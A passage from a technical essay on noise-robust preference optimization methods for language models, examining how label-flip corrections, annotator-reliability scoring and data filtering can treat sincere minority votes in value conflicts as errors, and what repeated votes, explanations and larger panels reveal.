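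Liang and colleagues found that rDPO beat ordinary DPO in all six combinations of model and dataset when they flipped 40% of the labels, but lost in all six, by between 0.6 and 3.6 percentage points, when they left the labels alone. They attribute the losses to the difficulty of matching ε to the real proportion of flips. The correction therefore helped with artificial flips but not with the disagreements and errors already in the original labels.

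### A separate flip rate for each pair

A single flip rate for a whole dataset is unrealistic, because annotators make more mistakes on long or difficult comparisons. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, therefore estimate one for every pair. Their method, flipping-aware DPO or FA-DPO, divides annotation into two stages. Annotators first form a preference, which follows the Bradley-Terry model and can itself be split. Then distraction, or somebody tampering with the data, may reverse the recorded label. If P is the model's probability for the labelled winner, the loss is

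loss = −log[(1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P)]

The strength with which training pushes the model towards the labelled winner is

push = (1 − P) × (1 − 2ε)P / [(1 − 2ε)P + ε]

When the model is undecided (P = 0.5), this simplifies to 0.5 − ε, where ε is the estimated flip rate. The push is 0.5 when the estimated rate is zero, 0.3 when it is 0.2, 0.1 when it is 0.4, and zero when it is 0.5. Above 0.5, the push is negative, so training moves the model towards the response the annotator rejected.

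Xu and colleagues see both features as advantages. They interpret a flip rate of 0.5 as inherent ambiguity, which the method filters out automatically, and a higher rate as a sign that the label needs correcting. But their two stages separate ambiguity from flipping. If people are evenly split between the two responses and everyone votes as they intended, the split arises in the first stage and the flip rate is zero. The model should then learn to predict 50% instead of learning nothing from the pair.

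FA-DPO tells the stages apart using the responses' length, their improbability under the language model, and their reward margins. These features may well indicate how hard a comparison is, but they contain no information about whether an annotator would withdraw the vote. Xu and colleagues fit the flip-rate estimator after a short period of ordinary training, because neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise errors. A minority's sincere votes also go against the general pattern, so an early model could misclassify them as flips.

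If FA-DPO assigned the flatmate pair a flip rate of 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4, the ten votes would give the same predicted preference for helping as under rDPO, which is 67%, 75% or 100% respectively. At an estimated rate of 0.6, the formula for the true share gives (0.6 − 0.6)/(1 − 1.2) = 0, so the method would treat a six-to-four vote for helping as proof that everyone prefers the refusal.

### A loss that ignores the size of the majority

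ROPO, short for robust preference optimization, does not need a flip rate. Liang and colleagues start from the fact that DPO pushes hardest on labels that the model strongly disagrees with, which are also the ones most likely to be wrong. They add a second term to the loss, equal to the probability the model gives to the rejected response. If a share q of the votes went to A and the model gives A a probability of P, this term averages

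q(1 − P) + (1 − q)P

For the flatmate pair, that is 0.6 − 0.2P, which is lowest when P is 1. The same is true for any vote above 50%. Random flips at a rate below one half can shrink a majority but can't reverse it in the long run, so the best prediction stays the same however many flips there are. The term keeps the prediction the same by ignoring the size of the majority, but in a value conflict that size is the only evidence of the minority's votes in the data.

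Liang and colleagues recognise this problem. They keep some of the DPO loss because its softer predictions "could potentially avoid discrimination against minorities". In their main experiments, however, the new term has 14 times the weight of the DPO loss. The combined loss is lowest where

P − q + 14(1 − 2q)P(1 − P) = 0

For a vote share of 0.6, the solution is about 0.88. The remaining DPO loss therefore prevents complete certainty, but the model still learns to predict that nearly nine votes in ten favor helping, instead of six.

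During training, ROPO also removes the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. In one test on TL;DR, 60% of the removed pairs had labels that the researchers had flipped, and 40% had their original labels. When the researchers used DPO's loss to choose which pairs to remove, 34% had flipped labels. Liang and colleagues worry that the filter could discard important prompts, such as one meant to reduce occupational discrimination, because of a bad label. They compensate by generating new responses to the discarded prompts and treating these as worse than the original ones. This keeps the prompts in training but still loses the preference between the two original responses.

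The full ROPO method was much more resistant to artificial label flips than DPO. On TL;DR with 40% of labels flipped, Mistral-7B won 75.8% of comparisons after ROPO and 49.6% after DPO. Without added flips, the win rates were 79.0% and 63.0%, a gap that Liang and colleagues interpret as evidence of noise in the original data. But the newly generated pairs could explain some of that gap. When they tested the new loss on UltraFeedback without filtering or new pairs, it helped only after they had flipped labels. On the original labels, it lowered the win rate from 90.6% to 89.2%.

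### Scoring the annotators

Dawid and Skene's method from 1979 looks for errors in people instead of pairs. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply it to preference data in a method called reliability-guided preference optimization, or RGPO. Each annotator has a confusion matrix, a table of how often that person votes for A, votes for B or declares a tie when the true answer is A, B or a tie. For a given set of votes, the probability that the true answer is t is proportional to

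π(t) × C₁(t, vote 1) × C₂(t, vote 2) × …

Here π(t) is how common the answer t is in the whole dataset, and C₁ and C₂ are the annotators' confusion matrices. The true answers and the matrices are both unknown, so the method estimates the answers from the current matrices, compares every annotator's votes with those answers to update the matrices, and repeats until the estimates settle. An annotator's reliability score is their probability of matching the true answer, averaged over the three possible answers.

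RGPO drops the pairs it infers to be ties and gives each remaining pair a single winner. It then reduces the weight of pairs on which reliable annotators disagree. Let P be the share of the vote for A, ignoring ties and counting each vote in proportion to the annotator's reliability. The entropy of the vote, H, is 0 if it is unanimous and 1 if it is evenly split:

H = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

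At the paper's default setting, the example weight is

weight = ½ [1 + tanh(1 − H)]

The function tanh is 0 at 0 and about 0.76 at 1. If all annotators are equally reliable, the weights are as follows.

| Vote | Entropy | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 0 | 0.88 |
| 3-1 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| 6-4 | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| 2-2 | 1 | 0.50 |

The weight never falls below one half, so an evenly split pair has 57% as much influence as a unanimous one. RGPO also still picks a single winner for a split pair. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a question about good ways to keep food warm, two annotators preferred each response. RGPO picked response A as the winner, and training pushed the model only towards A, even though two people preferred B.

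### What RGPO improved

Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on MultiPref and on a version of HelpSteer2 that keeps individual ratings. They combined it with DPO and two related methods: SimPO, which uses no reference model, and IPO, which uses a squared error. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 before and after adding RGPO.

| Method | MultiPref, Llama-3-8B | MultiPref, Qwen2.5-7B | HelpSteer2, Llama-3-8B | HelpSteer2, Qwen2.5-7B |
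|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.6 → 38.3 | 50.8 → 52.0 | 28.8 → 31.8 | 44.3 → 46.4 |
| SimPO | 60.5 → 63.3 | 73.1 → 80.1 | 28.6 → 40.3 | 31.0 → 38.5 |
| IPO | 42.0 → 42.9 | 54.6 → 55.8 | 38.7 → 38.8 | 47.6 → 48.2 |

When raw win rates and a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, are included, RGPO was ahead in 32 of 36 comparisons, 15 of them by a statistically significant margin. Some of the largest gains were over a failed training run. SimPO on HelpSteer2 had reduced Llama's raw win rate from 31.6% to 12.3%, and RGPO brought it back up to 25.6%.

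The reduced weights seem to help only when combined with the inferred winners. When Huang and colleagues applied the weights to ordinary majority labels on MultiPref, DPO's length-controlled win rate rose by only 0.2 percentage points and its Arena-Hard score fell by 1.2. Using the inferred winners without the weights raised the two scores by 1.9 and 1.7 points, and the full method raised them by 2.8 and 2.9.

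That step discards many more pairs. A simple count of the votes gives a tie on 12% of MultiPref pairs, but RGPO infers a tie on 29%. On HelpSteer2 the share rises from 12% to 32%. Since all the models trained without ties, RGPO used about a fifth less data. Training also took about a fifth less time. Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to a better training signal, but the smaller dataset is enough to explain it. Without a comparison that removes as many contested pairs by a simpler rule, it isn't clear how much the reliability scores matter.

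The HelpSteer2 results raise the same doubt. That dataset does not identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated everyone in the same position in the list of ratings as one person. Their six "annotators" represent a pool of roughly 1,000 people. They argue that ratings differ systematically by position, so the positions still carry useful information. But a score for the third position can't identify a careless individual, and RGPO improved the results anyway.

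MultiPref also asked annotators how confident they were, and they described only 4% of their votes as unconfident or as random guesses. Annotators preferred opposite responses on at least 39% of pairs, and each of those pairs had at least one dissenter among its four voters, so they must have felt fairly sure of most dissenting votes. They could still have been wrong, but they rarely thought they were guessing.

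### How a consistent minority becomes unreliable

A reliability model can penalise people for their values. Suppose the same ten annotators judge many pairs and never declare a tie. On half of the pairs, such as questions of fact, all ten agree. On the other half, which are requests like the flatmate one, the same six always prefer to help and the same four always prefer to refuse. RGPO's calculation will count the six as right every time, because that implies four errors per contested pair instead of six.

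The six then have a reliability of 1. The four match the inferred truth on only half of the pairs, so their reliability is 0.5. The weighted vote for helping on the flatmate request becomes

6 / (6 + 4 × 0.5) = 0.75

The method now makes the recorded six-to-four vote look like three to one and raises the pair's weight from 0.51 to 0.59, although none of the four people in the minority made a mistake. It will also give them less influence on other pairs, including ones that have nothing to do with privacy or caution.

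Huang and colleagues anticipate this kind of concern. They write that the inferred preference "is not intended to force a single objectively correct answer" but serves as a statistical summary of conflicting votes. That is a reasonable aim, and the training target could reflect some doubt if RGPO used the estimated probabilities as soft labels. But RGPO keeps only the likelier winner, and the paper elsewhere calls the result the "latent ground truth". In the example above, even the probabilities would not help, because the calculation leaves almost no doubt that the six are right.

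They also say that the method does not unfairly penalise annotators who happen to judge many ambiguous pairs, since it estimates reliability and true preferences together. But the formula has no term for how contested a pair is. An annotator in the minority who saw only the flatmate-like requests would get a reliability of 0. Huang and colleagues found that most of the very low scores on MultiPref belonged to people who had judged only a few pairs, so a low score can also mean that the method had little data on that person.

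### Removing contested pairs before training

RGPO reduces the influence of a contested pair, but dataset builders can eliminate it by leaving the pair out. The original release of HelpSteer2 excluded samples with high disagreement, so they have zero weight in any training on that release. A developer who downloads such a dataset may never learn which subjects divided the annotators.

When a dataset has only one label per pair, builders have to guess which pairs are doubtful. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on the HH dialogues, each with the data in a different order, and called their average margin on a pair its preference strength. They then trained new reward models on separate tenths of the data. Models trained on the weakest 20% of pairs, which had negative margins, did worse than chance on validation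 data. Models trained on the next 20%, with margins around zero, were right about half the time. Reversing the labels of the weakest pairs made them useful. The researchers recommend reversing labels that seem wrong and using label smoothing for doubtful ones.

Some of their examples are convincing. In one, a user asked how to study efficiently for a test. The recorded winner was "That's a tough one", and the loser was a full paragraph of practical advice. The average margin for this pair was −5.9. In an ambiguous pair, with a margin of almost exactly zero, the user asked for a running routine and both responses only asked what kind the user wanted.

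Their example of a strong preference is closer to the flatmate case. A user asked for a singer's home address, one response refused and the other claimed to provide it, and the models favoured the refusal by 9.2. Most people would probably agree. But all ten models learned from the same labels, so their agreement reflects a regular pattern in the data and is weak evidence of how many people share the preference. If the models extended that pattern to a creditor looking for a former flatmate, a vote for helping would look like an error, and Wang and colleagues' procedure could reverse it.

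Pan and colleagues' method, SelectiveRM, depends on a similar kind of consistency. It compares each label with the reward model's predictions for texts with similar meanings, and ignores a set proportion of the data, choosing what fits worst. Like Selective DPO, it could therefore discard the minority's labels on requests such as the flatmate one.

Skywork-Reward-V2 applies this approach on a much larger scale. Liu and colleagues collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. In the first stage, language models rated how controversial and how objective each pair was. They rated 74% of the pairs low in controversy and 6% high. Human annotators started with the objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded any pair whose better response they couldn't determine. The second stage involved no further human labelling. One of the main tests for keeping a pair was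 whether its label agreed with a reward model trained on the human-checked data, and also with either another reward model or a group of language models.

The curation improved benchmark results. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs brought almost no benefit, while adding curated pairs raised scores steadily. Liu and colleagues also report, as a preliminary finding, that mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on superficial features such as text format. This is a practical reason to filter such pairs even if neither side is wrong.

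But the benchmarks favour this kind of data. Liu and colleagues observe that the test pairs they looked at had a clear winner, so a reward model can score just as well on such tests without learning where people disagree. They acknowledge that their protocol "may not fully capture minority preferences", partly because it is often impossible to say which response to a subjective question is better.

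Liu and colleagues also reversed the labels on some of the 14 million discarded pairs and added these pairs to the training data, which raised the average score of their best reward model from 85.8 to 88.6. The gain suggests that many of the original labels were wrong by the standards of the benchmarks, but they did not have the budget to check the reversed pairs. If an annotator sincerely preferred a refusal in one of those pairs, the dataset now records that person as preferring the response that helps.

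## Can a value conflict be told from a mistake?

A noise-robust method would leave value conflicts alone if it corrected only the votes that annotators would withdraw. But with one vote per pair, no method can reliably identify those votes, even with a perfect reward model.

### What one vote can reveal

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, calculate the limit. Suppose a detector knows exactly what share of people prefer each response. It sees one recorded vote, which is equally likely to be genuine or reversed, and has to decide which. Its best strategy is to trust a vote for the more popular response and reject a vote for the other. It will then be wrong with probability

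error = 1 / (1 + e^|d|)

where d is the true reward margin. This is the same as the share of people who prefer the less popular response. The detector is therefore wrong 40% of the time on a 60-40 pair and 10% of the time on a 90-10 pair. On an evenly split pair, it does no better than a coin toss.

Few datasets have so many reversed labels, but a lower flip rate doesn't solve the problem. At a flip rate of 10%, 9% of the recorded votes on a 90-10 pair are sincere votes for the less popular response (0.9 × 0.1), and another 9% are reversed votes for the popular one (0.1 × 0.9), so a dissenting vote is as likely to be sincere as mistaken. If the true split on the flatmate pair is 60-40, the figures are 36% and 6%, so six out of seven recorded votes for the refusal are sincere.

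Luo and colleagues also prove that finding every flip among n pairs requires margins of about log n. For 10,000 pairs that is 9.2, or odds of 10,000 to one on every pair, so finding every flip is possible only in data where people hardly disagree.

### What RW-DPO does with a doubtful label

RW-DPO gives each pair a reliability weight w between 0 and 1. This weight replaces 1 − ε in the FA-DPO loss, so training trusts the label at w = 1, ignores it at w = ½ and reverses it at w = 0. An example weight would instead multiply the loss. RW-DPO also adds a penalty for lowering w. The method first trains a model with DPO, sets the weights from that model's margins, and then trains again. The weight stays at exactly 1 if the margin agrees with the label or contradicts it only mildly. It falls as the contradiction grows, and it can reach 0 because the penalty stops rising at a certain point.

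Luo and colleagues tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, using about 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback with some labels reversed at random. They then used a reward model to compare each trained model's outputs with those of a model trained by DPO on the original labels, so a 50% win rate means the two were equally good. PLC-DPO, another method from 2026, blends every label with its opposite according to a fixed rule.

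| | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate: DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Win rate: rDPO, given the true flip rate | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| Win rate: PLC-DPO | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Win rate: RW-DPO | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |
| Share of PLC-DPO's correction that fell on flipped pairs | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Share of RW-DPO's correction that fell on flipped pairs | 26% | 43% | 51% |

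RW-DPO's win rate did not fall as more labels were flipped, but the method reduced the weight of only about 30% of the flipped labels, along with 11–13% of the others. PLC-DPO did just as well, although the pairs it corrected were flipped no more often than chance would predict. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels had been flipped. A good win rate is therefore weak evidence that a method identifies which labels are wrong.

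As the limit predicts, detection worked much better in simulations where only very lopsided pairs, with a true split of at least 97-3, had flipped labels. RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flipped labels and less than 1% of the others. But these simulations didn't test detection when labels are flipped on pairs where values conflict.

The guarantee for RW-DPO also leaves out genuine ties. It assumes that every label is either fully reliable or fully reversed, so the true w is always 1 or 0. A genuine tie has a weight of 0.5, and a single vote can't show whether the weight is 0.5 or 0.7, because either could have produced it. Luo and colleagues note that estimating such weights takes repeated annotations or some further structure, and they leave ties to future work. The guarantee also doesn't cover the settings they used for the language model.

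RW-DPO also requires the first DPO model to be roughly right already. If wrong labels cluster on one kind of request, they can teach that model a mistake even when they are a minority, and RW-DPO will then stay close to that mistake.

### Three votes are not many

Several votes per pair are better than one, but a small panel often gives the wrong impression. The table shows how often this would happen with randomly chosen annotators.

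| Panel size | A 90-10 pair appears contested | A 50-50 pair appears unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 25% |
| 5 | 41% | 6% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.2% |

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, of which 800 would split 90-10 in the whole population and 200 would split 50-50. Panels of three would disagree on 216 of the first group and 150 of the second. So nine in ten people would agree on 59% of the pairs that look contested, and 50 evenly split pairs would look unanimous. Larger panels make the share of dissenters more informative, though the presence of at least one dissenter becomes less so.

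Something similar happened in research on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither. For *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), researchers planned to check annotation quality with 12 items that had unanimous labels in an older dataset, but new annotators disagreed about those items too.

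A large panel accurately measures how judgments split but doesn't explain why. That takes a different kind of evidence, and no single test can identify all the likely causes of a dissenting vote.

| Cause of the vote | The same person votes again | The person reads other people's reasons | The request is made clearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless slip | Usually changes | Withdraws the vote | Little effect |
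| Missing knowledge | Repeats the vote | Often withdraws it | Little effect |
| Non-attitude | Changes at random | Could go either way | Little effect |
| Unclear request | Often repeats the vote | Sees the other reading | Agreement rises |
| Value conflict | Repeats the vote | Keeps it, but may respect the other reason | Disagreement remains |

### Asking the same person again

The flatmate vote alone is compatible with a flip rate of 0, 0.3 or 0.4, but a second round of voting would help to tell zero from the others. If slips on the two occasions are independent, the chance that someone with a firm view votes the same way twice is

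(1 − ε)² + ε²

The chance that an annotator gives the same vote twice is 100% with no flips, 58% at a flip rate of 0.3 and 52% at a rate of 0.4. If all ten annotators repeated their votes, the flip rate would almost certainly not be 0.3, because at that rate all ten would repeat their votes only about once in 230 attempts.

Researchers rarely run this test. Harvey and colleagues cite a finding that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics report it. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) is an exception. Its annotators scored how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. They agreed only modestly about similarity of meaning, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. But when the same people saw a pair again after a long delay, in the opposite order, nobody's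 score moved by more than one point. One point is a large shift on a five-point scale, and similarity is not a moral question. Still, if annotators apply different standards, we would expect them to disagree with one another while each stays consistent over time.

Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a task with 10,000 ratings would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend putting at least 20 other items between the two showings so that people don't simply remember their answer. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) cites the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff's warning that repeating questions can make annotators careless or let their standards slip as they tire. A small sample of repeated items can show which annotators are erratic, but to explain the split on one pair, a developer would have to ask everybody who voted on it.

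Consistent judgments are only limited evidence of a value conflict. An annotator who doesn't know the mathematics will choose the wrong algorithm again when asked a second time. Ghafouri and colleagues describe an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean informative, while others take it to mean emotionally supportive. That annotator would pass any consistency test, but the disagreement may be about what the word means rather than about values.

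### Does inconsistency mean there is no preference?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether a vote reflects a preference before deciding how to combine it with others. They cite an annotator who gave harmfulness ratings of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. The wording of the reactor requests may have affected other annotators too, since the average ratings were 80 and 65.

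Their most prominent result is that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the majority harm label on 18.6% of the prompts in PluriHarms. To measure consistency, the researchers sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings and counted a low ratio as consistent. The measure does not compare repeated answers to the same question.

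That measure can penalise careful judgment. Someone who rates every privacy question as harmful gets a low ratio. Someone who approves of a question about how schools store grades but objects to one about a particular child gets a higher ratio, even though their values may be just as firm.

The details also suggest a smaller effect than the headline figure, which seems to combine two results. In a simulation with panels of five, using only the more consistent half of the annotators changed the majority label on 17 of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms (11%), and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11 (7%). Some labels would probably change with any random half, because a small change in who votes can reverse a close result.

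The more consistent half of raters scored prompts as more harmful by an average of 13 points out of 100, so a developer who kept only their ratings would get a stricter chatbot. If the consistency measure partly reflects how people judge harm, and not just how carefully they answer, the filter would favour one side of a value conflict while appearing to remove noise.

Another objection is that people may change their answers because they are truly ambivalent. Someone who cares about both the unpaid debt and the risk of stalking might vote to help on Monday and to refuse on Thursday. Ghafouri and colleagues partly agree. They write that someone who chooses the same response in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. They want to separate such cases from non-attitudes.

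Repeated votes alone can't distinguish a value conflict from a mistake. Suppose all ten annotators are ambivalent about the flatmate request and each votes to help 60% of the time. They would repeat their votes 52% of the time, the same rate as if all ten firmly wanted to help but voted the wrong way by mistake 40% of the time. The right target is 60% in the first case and 100% in the second.

Ghafouri and colleagues therefore also consider the content. They examined 44 cases in PRISM in which someone had given the same response clearly different scores, and classed 57% as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. They classed none of the four cases on value-laden subjects as a non-attitude. This is partly because their method assumes that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting. But the result suggests that erratic votes on contested moral questions should be taken more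 seriously than those on greetings. The researchers leave open whether filtering or reweighting votes by consistency improves a reward model.

### Asking for reasons

The most direct way to find annotation errors is to show annotators their earlier reasoning and ask if they stand by it. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues did this for natural language inference in *VariErr NLI* (2024). They wanted to separate errors from human label variation, Barbara Plank's term for disagreement in which more than one label is plausible (*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, 2022).

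Four annotators gave each of 500 items one or more labels and wrote a sentence to justify each label. At least a month later, they read all 1,933 explanations, including their own, with the names removed and judged whether each made sense. The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation.

In one item, four annotators judged whether a newspaper insert could cost as much as $5, given a text saying that the price "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents". One thought this followed from the text, but on a second look all four rejected the explanation, including the annotator who wrote it. Another thought the text ruled it out and also withdrew the label, although two of the others found the explanation reasonable. The remaining two had written that the text gives no upper limit, and they stood by their answer.

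| Labels kept | Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) | Different labels per item |
|---|---|---|
| All original labels | 0.35 | 1.76 |
| Those whose authors stood by them | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Those that most of the other annotators accepted | 0.69 | 1.28 |

Annotators withdrew at least one label on 37.6% of the items, so errors were common. But they stood by 89% of their explanations, and much of the disagreement remained. The items came from a set that people had already disagreed on, so neither figure applies to ordinary data.

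The last row is harder to interpret than the second. When annotators reject a colleague's reason, they may have spotted a mistake, or the majority may be outvoting the minority again. In a value conflict, only the colleague's own second thoughts are good evidence of an error. But other annotators' acceptance of the reason is still informative. If the six who wanted to help with the flatmate request agreed that the risk of stalking was a sensible reason to refuse, the split would look much more like a difference in priorities than a misunderstanding.

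Annotators' reasons can also reveal disagreement that doesn't show in their labels. In about 13% of the data for *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), annotators chose the same label but understood the text differently.

Automatic methods were worse than people at finding the errors in VariErr. Weber-Genzel and colleagues used each method to rank the labels from most to least suspicious. The top 100 included 47 errors when ranked by the other annotators' judgments and 46 when ranked by GPT-4, which could read the explanations. The best method that relied on how a small model learned each label found about 24, against 15 expected by chance. Developers use similar signals to select hard preference pairs. Combining this signal with the number of votes for each label, however, gave the best overall ranking. GPT-4 is now an old model, and *EVADE* (2025) has since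 explored whether language models can write and check the explanations themselves. On moral questions, a model's own leanings may also affect how it checks reasons.

If the reasons suggest that people imagined different situations, the developer can fill in the details and ask again. For example, the developer could add a court judgment for the unpaid rent to the flatmate request. If all ten people then said the chatbot should help, the original split would have been about what the user intended. If some still said no because they believed a chatbot should never help to locate a private person, the disagreement would be about values. But the new votes apply only to the revised request. A real user may not supply a court judgment, and the chatbot will still have to answer.

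### Following dissent from one item to the next

Slips should be independent of each other, while a person's values should affect their votes repeatedly. If someone slips 40% of the time and thinks requests like the flatmate one should be answered, the chance that they vote to refuse ten in a row is about one in 10,000. Annotator-reliability models can score the same pattern as incompetence, so it needs a more careful reading.

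In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the VariErr judgments with a statistical model of whether a given judge would accept a given author's explanation. The model separates the effects of the item, the author, the judge and the pairing of author and judge. If items explain nearly all the variation, people are probably trying to measure the same thing and finding some cases difficult. If judges or pairings explain a lot of it, people may be applying different standards.

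Chew and colleagues found that an average judge accepts an average explanation about 91% of the time. Using their model, they estimate that acceptance falls to 78% when the item is one standard deviation harder than usual, 76% when the judge is one standard deviation stricter, and 86% when the author and judge are one standard deviation less compatible. Who wrote the explanation made little difference by itself. They conclude that the disagreement reflects systematic differences between people more than random noise around a common answer.

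With only four annotators, that conclusion is fragile. In four of the 16 author-judge combinations, people also judged their own explanations. If people are more lenient with their own reasoning, this would appear in the model as a special compatibility between author and judge. Strictness, the largest effect, need not reflect values either. Chew and colleagues warn that patterned disagreement does not prove that several answers are right. Two people may agree because they share a shortcut or had the same training, and specialists may differ from novices because they know more.

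*NUTMEG* (2025) applies a similar idea to groups. Its statistical model estimates each annotator's competence and whether groups consistently give different labels, so it can discount spam without treating a group's shared view as an error. This can work only if the groups match the real divisions in opinion. For chatbot safety, groups based on people's earlier judgments would probably work better than demographic ones.

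### More votes instead of more weight

These tests are slow. Each VariErr annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or nearly 20 minutes per item for all annotators combined. A developer could spend that much time on a few hundred contested pairs, but not on every pair in a large dataset.

Active learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with choosing which examples to label next. Its simplest rule is to pick those the model is least sure about. This works badly on evenly split pairs, because the model will remain unsure which way the next person will vote however many votes it has seen. Researchers call this irreducible part aleatoric uncertainty and the part that more data can remove epistemic uncertainty. A widely used method from 2011, Bayesian active learning by disagreement, tries to target only the second part. It compares the predictions of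 several plausible models:

expected information = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

H is again the entropy, here of a prediction. If two reward models both predict 60% support for helping with the flatmate request, the result is 0.97 − 0.97 = 0, and another vote would not help to show which model is right. If one predicts 90% and the other 30%, the average is still 60%, but the result is 0.97 − 0.68, or about 0.3, so another vote would help.

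The method depends on models that can predict when people disagree, which reward models trained on majority labels usually can't do. If two such reward models made confident but opposite predictions about a pair, the formula would rate the pair as highly informative, even if people were evenly and permanently divided on it.

Collecting more votes reduces uncertainty about the share of votes, but some uncertainty about the next vote is irreducible. If 60% of voters prefer one option in a pair, the standard error of the observed share is 28 percentage points with three votes, 15 with ten and 5 with a hundred. A developer who only wants to know which option wins may have little reason to collect more votes on an evenly split pair. But a developer who wants to estimate the share needs about 2.8 times as many votes for a 50-50 pair as for a 90-10 pair to reach the same precision.

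If most of the disagreement comes from difficult items, Chew and colleagues recommend spending the budget on clearer items and instructions. If it comes from differences between people, they recommend collecting repeated judgments, explanations and information about the annotators.

One practical plan is to collect three votes on every pair and seven more wherever the first three disagree. For the 1,000 pairs in the earlier example, this takes about 5,600 votes instead of the 10,000 needed for ten votes on every pair. It would still miss the 50 evenly split pairs whose first three votes happened to agree, so a random sample of unanimous pairs should get extra votes too.

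Tripling a pair's example weight would be much cheaper than collecting more votes on it, but only new votes provide new evidence. New votes can also increase the pair's weight by accident, because a pair with ten votes entered as separate training examples has more than three times the influence of a pair with three. A developer who wants better information about contested pairs without giving them more influence has to average the votes on each pair before training.

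## What happens when contested labels are dropped, outvoted or kept?

A developer who has several votes on each example can drop the contested examples, take the majority vote, or keep every vote. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests all three approaches on the same human ratings.

### Five training sets from one set of ratings

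Ali and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five prompts related to gender, each with one chatbot response, and rated every response on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The responses came from a model without safety filters, which was sometimes given instructions, such as to answer as someone who believes in patriarchy. About three people rated each of the 1,761 responses, and their ratings differed in 85% of cases, counting even differences between "agree" and "strongly agree".

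The researchers turned the toxicity ratings into five training sets and used DPO to train seven open models on each. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, then scored the toxicity of the trained models' responses from 0 to 1. The paper doesn't give the size of each training set, so the table's middle column is an estimate based on the number of ratings.

| Training set | Labels available | Fall in toxicity score |
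|---|---|---|
| Every rating | 5,475 | 0.242 |
| Average rating, rounded | 1,761 | 0.229 |
| Most common rating (majority vote) | 1,761 | 0.158 |
| First rater only | 1,761 | 0.146 |
| Only responses with full consensus | About 260 | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries information that majority voting discards. But keeping every rating also kept about three times as many labels as majority voting did. The consensus set had only 260 labels, about a twentieth of the full set, so its poor result may be due only to its small size.

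Averaging is a fairer comparison because it produces one label per response, just as majority voting does. It still reduced toxicity by 45% more than majority voting, so the number of labels can't explain the whole gap. However, averaging doesn't preserve disagreement, since ratings of 1 and 5 become a neutral 3. Its success could equally mean that individual ratings are noisy and averaging cancels some of the noise.

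Majority voting was also at a disadvantage in this experiment. With three raters and five options, all three can easily choose different ratings, and the researchers broke these ties at random. If the ratings are 2, 4 and 5, the average rounds to 4, but the "majority" label is 2 one time in three. Majority voting then amounts to picking one rater at random, which probably explains why it did little better than using the first rater. Ties are rarer when three people choose between two responses, so the 53% figure may not apply to preference pairs.

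The experiment also treated lower toxicity as better in every case, so a model could score well while ignoring raters who found a blunt answer acceptable. The results are better evidence about how to get a strong training signal from a few ratings than about how to represent both sides of a value conflict.

### How the raters' backgrounds affected the models

Ali and colleagues found that men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. If half of the women called a response toxic, about 45% of the men would. For emotional awareness, the odds of a higher rating were 27% higher for conservatives than for liberals, and 44% higher for Black participants than for White ones. Politics and ethnicity had no clear effect on toxicity ratings. People within each group still disagreed a great deal, with a Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity of 0.38 among women and 0.38 among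 men.

Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. On a similar scale for emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. Conservatives and Black participants gave higher marks for emotional awareness, but models trained on their ratings showed less of it, presumably because generous raters approve responses that stricter raters would mark down.

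These effects are smaller than the 0.084 difference in toxicity between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote. In this experiment, the rule for combining ratings mattered more than whether women or men gave them.

### Filtering with equal amounts of data

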